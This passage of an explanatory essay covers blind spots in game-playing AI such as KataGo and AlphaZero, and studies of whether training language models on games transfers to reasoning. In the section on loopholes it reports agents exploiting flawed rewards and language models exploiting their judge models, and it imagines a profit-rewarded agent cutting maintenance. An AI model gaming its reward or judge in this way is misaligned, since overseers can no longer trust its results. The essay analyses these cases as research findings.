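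The same pattern appears in Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular chocolate bar and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports that AlphaZero made every winning move in test games on square boards, where the first player can win by keeping the two sides symmetrical. On slightly rectangular boards, which have no such simple plan, it matched perfect play only 60.9% of the time at 9 by 10 and 47.4% at 10 by 11. AlphaZero seems to have learned a strategy that works on square boards rather than the deeper structure of the game.

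Chess programs have such gaps too, though search usually makes up for them. Zhou and Riis give a position from a real game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate in five moves after examining over a million positions. A conventional chess program would find it almost instantly. So the failure is partly due to AlphaZero's kind of search, which focuses on moves the network rates highly and may barely examine those it rates poorly.

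More variety in training can help. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Tom Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind trained a team of AlphaZero players that shared one network and were rewarded for playing differently. The team solved twice as many hard chess puzzles as a single AlphaZero, including positions based on one by the physicist Roger Penrose, in which one side has far more pieces but can't break through a locked wall of pawns. Choosing the best-suited player for each opening also made the team about 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero. A team gets more attempts at each puzzle, but this one also outperformed a team of more similar players, so the extra attempts don't fully explain its results.

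The result suggests that some blind spots come from training a single player that settles into one style. But nobody in the study trained an attacker against the team. Extra variety also might not protect a Go program, since KataGo was still vulnerable after nine rounds of new attackers.

### Missing concepts or ordinary gaps?

Tseng and colleagues take KataGo's failures as evidence that it doesn't represent a feature that human amateurs learn easily. Wu's interview offers some support for a milder reading, in which more training should gradually fix these failures. Looping groups are rare and their exceptions to the usual rules confuse people at first, so a program trained on ordinary games will naturally have trouble with them. Strong programs have also struggled with other unusual shapes, as Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* notes in discussing a famous old Go problem whose solution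 is still uncertain.

The best evidence for telling these explanations apart comes from how the program handles new examples. Someone who understands why a ring is in danger can recognize the same danger in a larger ring or one with a different group inside. KataGo trained on many rings and still lost to variations that Tseng and colleagues consider no harder for people. This favours the missing-concept explanation, at least for rings, but it doesn't show that such agents lack concepts in general. Researchers found many human concepts inside AlphaZero's chess network, and KataGo couldn't play as well as it does without good judgement of ordinary groups.

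Nim gives weaker support for the same conclusion. A person who knows Bouton's rule can play with 50 heaps as correctly as with five, while the program got worse with each added heap. But most people learn the rule from somebody who knows the proof rather than by playing, so a fair comparison would give human players the same practice games and no explanation.

Human professionals haven't faced a comparable test in Go either. KataGo's attacker could play a frozen copy of it as many times as necessary, whereas a professional who lost a ring of stones would watch for one in the next game. People may have blind spots that an equally persistent opponent could find. Still, it's hard to imagine a professional losing most games to an opponent whom amateurs beat.

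Researchers could test whether more training is closing the gap by giving a new attacker the same amount of computation against each major KataGo network since 2022, with every network searching equally deeply. If the attacker's win rate fell steadily from each network to the next, including with ring shapes that nobody had added to the training data, the ordinary-gap explanation would become much more convincing. If KataGo improved only on shapes in its training data, that would be strong evidence that it still hasn't learned the general idea.

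## Does skill at exploiting one game carry over to other games and other problems?

Researchers agree that a program trained only on Go can't play chess or run a company, but they disagree about what its success at Go implies. Some take it as evidence that learning from reward can produce new knowledge in almost any field. Others attribute it to an enormous amount of practice at one task.

### What the two sides argue

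In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue for training agents on their own experience. They argue that a system that imitates people can become competent at what people already do, but can't find a new theorem by imitation, because the theorem isn't in the human record. An agent that acts and observes the results produces its own training data, which improves as the agent does.

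They also want rewards to be "grounded", meaning based on the consequences of an action rather than on a person's opinion of it beforehand. For example, a judge who rated moves one at a time would probably have given AlphaGo's move 37 a low rating, and a program trained on those ratings would have learned to avoid it.

Dharna and colleagues address the related question of whether a trained model can do more than fill the gaps between its examples. They think reward-driven systems can, because reward reinforces whatever works, whether or not a human has done it before. Besides games, they cite systems that learned to run data centres efficiently and control the plasma in fusion reactors.

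In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill over a range of tasks, adjusted for how hard it is to generalize to those tasks. Skill is only the output of this process, and with unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, developers can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it hardly generalizes at all. A later commentary, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), applies this to chess and Go, where training data can inflate performance. On this view, AlphaZero's strength at chess should be discounted because it played 44 million games to get there, and a program that played as well after 10,000 games would be more impressive.

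The same commentary questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the practical objection that ARC-AGI, the series of puzzle tests built on Chollet's definition, may measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle. Efficiency also matters little to someone who only wants the answer. A new corner pattern is just as useful to a Go professional even if the program needed millions of games to find it.

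The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing agents never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to the open-ended problems of real life. They are defending a way of training, while Chollet is mostly judging the trained system. People who discuss game exploits often add another claim, that an agent good at finding loopholes in one game will find them elsewhere, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

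### Can a trained agent play a different game?

Agents that learned a single game have done badly outside it. AlphaDefect's network for one Slay the Spire 2 character lost every run with another character, although its win rates barely changed after a game patch. AlphaZero mastered nine variants of chess, but Tomašev and colleagues trained it from scratch on each. Eurisko is a partial exception, because some of its rules of thumb seem to have helped it win under new Traveller rules.

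Language models should find this easier, because they can read the rules of a new game. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation game. They then tested the copies on three games that none of them had trained on. These are the win rates against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash:

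| Model | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 28.1% | 97.6% | 79.9% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker | 27.7% | 98.8% | 81.6% |
| Trained on negotiation | 26.4% | 98.6% | 82.8% |
| Trained on all three | 31.6% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Instruction-tuned model, without this training | 25.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that training on each game builds a different skill, such as probabilistic thinking from poker. Their best evidence comes from Pig Dice, a game of deciding when to stop rolling. The specialist trained on poker won 91.7% of its games against the other two specialists, while the one trained on negotiation won 1.1%. But all three did about equally well against Gemini, so the large difference between them seems to depend on the opponent.

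A bigger problem is that ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, gives nearly the same results without training on any of these games (last row of the table). The original model also won fewer games of tic-tac-toe than a program that moved at random, so it probably often failed to produce a legal move. Much of what carried over may have been the habit of reading the rules and answering in the required form. The model trained on all three games still beats the instruction-tuned one by 2 to 9 percentage points on each new game, which is modest evidence that more than this habit carried over.

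### Training on games and testing on mathematics

SPIRAL's more surprising result concerns mathematics. During training, the model writes out its reasoning before each move and plays both sides. The training algorithm then gives each side the advantage

$$A = R - b$$

where $R$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and $b$ is the average recent result for that game and that side. Suppose the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3. A win then counts for only 0.7, and a loss counts for −1.3. A positive advantage makes everything the player wrote more likely, including the reasoning, so a way of thinking that helps in poker can become more common elsewhere. Without the separate averages, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its general reasoning scores fell.

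Liu and colleagues trained five models on the three games and tested them on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics. For comparison, they also had each model imitate 25,000 games by a larger model. The table gives average scores:

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
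| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play beat imitation every time. The three models without much earlier training in answering questions gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two that already had such training gained 2 points or less. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4%. Kuhn poker has only three cards and can't contain much mathematics, so it more likely taught the model to use what it already knew.

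Liu and colleagues looked for the mechanism of transfer by having another model label the reasoning. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of game records and 71% of maths solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of game records but only 28% of maths solutions. Useful transfer would produce this pattern, since most maths problems don't call for an expected value. However, case-by-case analysis is also a standard way to solve maths problems, so its frequency doesn't establish that the model learned it from games.

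The size of the effect is uncertain too. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran SPIRAL's published code, and the trained model scored 45% on AMC-23, a set of American competition problems, compared with 50% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The set usually has 40 problems, so the drop is only two problems and isn't evidence of harm, but it doesn't fit well with a 19-point gain.

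Feng and colleagues blame the reward. A win reinforces "a king beats a queen" as strongly as a careful list of cases, though only the second habit is any use in algebra. Their own method has GPT-4 score how abstract the reasoning is ($\varphi$, from 0 to 1) and how well it develops during the game ($\psi$, from −1 to 1). The advantage becomes

$$A_{\text{mod}} = A\,\varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

so a win through purely game-specific reasoning earns almost nothing. With this change, the model reached 60% on AMC-23 and doubled its score on a harder competition from 10% to 20%, which is probably from three problems to six. This is weaker evidence for games than it appears, because GPT-4 was rewarding the kind of reasoning that mathematicians use. Some of the mathematics may have come from the judge.

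A stronger comparison comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*. They had language models write 26 new two-player games, and rejected any game that a second model, working only from the written rules, implemented differently. A larger model played the games against itself, and Qwen3-4B-Base learned from its reasoning and moves. The researchers gave other copies the same amount of text from the same teacher, but on different material:

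| What the small model learned from | Average over 13 sets of questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 45.5% |
| The teacher playing SPIRAL's three games | 60.6% |
| The teacher reasoning about things other than games | 60.8% |
| The teacher playing the larger collection of games | 62.5% |
| The larger collection, followed by self-play | 64.9% |

Learning from the teacher without any games gives 15.3 of the 17 points gained with the larger collection of games. Most of the improvement therefore comes from copying a better reasoner, and variety in the games adds a little. The final 2.4 points come from self-play without a teacher, so this comparison does not account for them.

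*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) compared games with other training material by applying the same reinforcement learning to three copies of a newer small model, Qwen3.5-4B. One copy trained on 100 puzzle and arcade tasks drawn as grids of text symbols, another on 100 maths problems and the third on 100 programming problems. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles and exercises, the original model scored 56.0%, the code-trained copy 59.0%, the maths-trained copy 62.3% and the game-trained copy 63.5%.

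The game-trained copy's margin over the maths-trained copy is small, and it disappeared or reversed when the researchers lowered the limit on answer length. Variety could explain the difference, because each game keeps generating new situations, while the maths copy trained on 100 fixed problems. The original model hit the length limit in 22.6% of its answers, compared with 6.5% for the game-trained copy. Finishing more answers could explain a good part of the 7-point gain over the original, although the maths and code copies also learned to finish sooner.

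Training on games helped the model with short, self-contained puzzles, some of which resemble games, but did not clearly help with maths or software repair. On recent maths competitions, the model scored 78.4% after the training, compared with 78.6% before. On two tests of repairing real software, it did slightly worse on one and slightly better on the other, and neither change was clearly more than chance.

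*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger effect. Training on moves ranked by a search of the game raised the average score on six maths tests from 24.1 to 36.6, and also helped in new games. But a Qwen3-8B model that already reasoned at length before answering had little left to gain in mathematics. As with SPIRAL, game training helped most where the model hadn't yet learned to fully use its abilities.

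### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

Researchers often test this by giving the original model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ each time, its chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$\text{Pass@}N = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

A model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 90% is useful, but the model could already solve the problem before that training.

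Training can even reduce the range of problems a model can solve. For example, a model might solve each of two problems on 1% of attempts before training, then solve one on 90% of attempts and never solve the other afterwards. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts falls from almost 100% to 50%.

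Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, often found this pattern after training models on mathematics, but they found the opposite on BoxNet, a puzzle that the original model almost never solved. Training raised success on one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. They trained on mathematics and code, so the results apply to game training only by analogy.

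They then compared how a model solved 240 questions before and after training. The trained model used fewer methods per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a method missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Those methods weren't necessarily new, because 16 answers are a small sample. A method the original model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such samples.

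Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often existing methods are used is enough to produce both patterns. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports a related case that is closer to games. After its basic training, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained only on puzzles, with no mathematics, yet it could solve more hard maths problems when given many attempts. But the reinforcement learning stage made it less likely to abandon an approach that wasn't working. Adding a bonus for novelty preserved some of that flexibility and improved transfer.

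The same question applies to AlphaGo. It estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37, so 1,024 samples from its model of human play would have included the move about 10% of the time. The model could therefore already produce the move, but professionals had no reason to choose it over the many bad moves that were equally rare. AlphaGo's search identified it as a good move. Finding the good options among the rare ones is the main difficulty in going beyond expert play, so "only reweighting" is a weaker criticism than it sounds.

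### Does a talent for loopholes carry over?

Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimization produces both discoveries and exploits, and their cases support this well. Agents exploited flaws in a boat race, in StarCraft and in NetHack, and language models exploited flaws in how other models judged their work. Any method that reinforces whatever earns reward can do this, so the tendency carries over to other problems where the method is used.

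Finding exploits in several games doesn't establish that a trained agent carries the habit from one game to another. The CoastRunners agent learned to circle one lagoon, and nothing it learned there would help it cheat at NetHack. If its developers trained agents on both games with flawed rewards, they would see exploits in both. A language model could plausibly learn something more general, such as looking for weaknesses in the scoring before trying the task. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on games with bugs and another on the same games with the bugs fixed, then give both a new task with a different flaw. If the first copy found the flaw more often, the habit would have transferred.

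SPIRAL tests whether learning to beat one opponent improves general reasoning. A copy of the model trained only against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but it gained less on the reasoning tests than the copy trained by self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit Gemini's habits. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but the win rate alone can't confirm it, since an agent that became a better player overall would also win more often.

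### General models in unfamiliar games

The newest language models offer a different kind of evidence because nobody trained them mainly to play one game. ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in Chollet's series, puts a system into small turn-based games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, reports that it first gave the games to about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

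GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations. In a run with those tools, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action counts to keep distinguishing people from AI.

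This is strong evidence that a general model can acquire a new skill with little practice. Chollet's definition also accounts for a system's prior knowledge, which the number of actions doesn't measure. GPT-6 Astra had already learned from far more text than anyone could read. But the human players had a lifetime of experience, and nobody has a good way to compare the two. ARC Prize itself says the result doesn't amount to general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

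ARC Prize's *Results* shows a rapid rise in scores, from 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. By 20 November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. GPT-6's score matches the one it got with OpenAI's tools, so the other high scores may also depend on similar tools.

On the same list, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test made of static puzzles, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Chollet designed both tests to measure general ability, but this failure to transfer makes it seem that ARC-AGI-1 measures skill at one kind of puzzle. The same could turn out to be true of ARC-AGI-3.

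*Agent Plasticity* (2026) tested whether current models improve with experience at familiar board games (chess, Go and Hex). Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level, but GPT-5.6 Sol improved about five times as much per dollar, and several models didn't reliably improve at all. Improvement per dollar depends partly on the prices companies charge, so it isn't a ranking of intelligence. The results do support Chollet's point that a high score is different from efficient learning.

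Long commercial games are harder. Chen and colleagues cite a report that the best general models win up to 35% of Slay the Spire 2 runs at the highest difficulty, using software that lets them operate the game. Those models played an earlier version of the game than AlphaDefect did, so the comparison is rough. Still, a general model without AlphaDefect's billion or more practice decisions wins perhaps half as often as AlphaDefect, and more often than the people who upload their runs.

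Such results are hard to interpret when the model has outside help. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports on AgenticSTS, a system that gives a language model the current state of the game, the relevant rules and a library of tactical advice. At the lowest difficulty, it won 6 of 10 runs with the library and 3 of 10 without any stored memory. The difference could easily be luck, because even if the library had no effect, six or more of the nine wins would fall in the library runs about 18% of the time.

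The developers then gave two other models the memory that the first had built up. One recipient's average score rose by 84.5% and the other's fell by 18.1%, and neither won a run. Even written advice about a single game doesn't reliably carry over from one model to another.

In Balatro, a single-player card game based on poker hands, a GPT-6 Astra bot has beaten what many players consider the hardest combination of deck and difficulty. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* reports that the model makes the strategic choices, while Python code does the calculations and another program checks which moves are legal. The bot's developer, Jacopo Attolini, says that it has won repeatedly, but he withdrew his first description of it as reliable. Without the number of attempts, we can't compare its win rate with an expert's. A fair comparison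 would also allow the expert a calculator.

The results still have value despite this help, and AlphaDefect's network also gets help from the game's own calculations. But the scores measure the model and its tools together, so judging how well the skill transfers requires knowing how much of the tooling people built for the particular game.

### Discovery where a program can check the answer

In mathematics, a proof checker plays a role close to that of the rules in Go. It is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it can reward an agent without a human judge. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then produced 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

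AI systems have since gone well beyond competition problems. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes a result about multiplying two large square tables of numbers. The school method takes about $n^3$ steps for tables with $n$ rows. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In October 2026, OpenAI published a faster method with an exponent of 9/4, and in November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower one. With the new method, doubling the number of rows in very large tables multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method.

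This is a clearer case of going beyond experts than any opening in Go. The answer contradicted what many specialists expected, outside researchers have re-proved the faster method, and the proof checker Lean has verified the exponent. A correct proof can't be refuted later, whereas an unusual Go move can look excellent until someone finds the right reply.

The result isn't evidence that skill at games transfers, however. To show that training on games helped, OpenAI would need to compare two versions of the model that differed only in whether they had that training. The result fits Silver and Sutton's view of the method better, since mathematics and Go both allow huge numbers of attempts and make it clear whether each one succeeded. But we can't tell from a finished proof how much of it came from trial and error and how much from existing human mathematics.

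Reinforcement learning has also worked on some problems outside games because they give quick, fairly exact feedback. Operators of a data centre can measure its electricity use, and physicists can see within moments whether a plasma is stable.

Chen and colleagues point out that logistics, investment and medical treatment resemble Slay the Spire 2, with hundreds of linked decisions, a lot of luck and a delayed result. But AlphaDefect could practise on the game's own code, whereas a logistics company has no exact copy of its customers and competitors. An agent trained in an approximate copy might learn to exploit the copy's errors, as the agent trained in an imitation of Doom did.

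Silver and Sutton answer that the world is full of signals to learn from, including profit, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. They suggest combining these according to what a user wants and correcting the combination when the user is dissatisfied. This could work well for a fitness assistant, because the user would notice bad advice within weeks. A company that rewards an agent for quarterly profit could have the same problem as in CoastRunners, but it may not notice for years that the agent has been raising profit by cutting maintenance.

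Applying these skills to war is even harder, because there are few cases to learn from and the enemy changes between them. Military planners use simulations, but Eurisko's fleet shows that an optimizer can exploit a simulation's rules. Lohn built his dynamite game to think about new technology in military and commercial competition. He accepts that such models are oversimplified and uses them as a baseline for asking where the real situation differs.

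In politics, people don't agree on what counts as winning. An election gives a definite result, but a government may also want lower unemployment, a stable currency and peace with its neighbours, and voters disagree about how much each is worth. An agent could learn to win elections in a simulation, but nobody could rerun the next ten years under the losing party to find out whether the country would have been better off.
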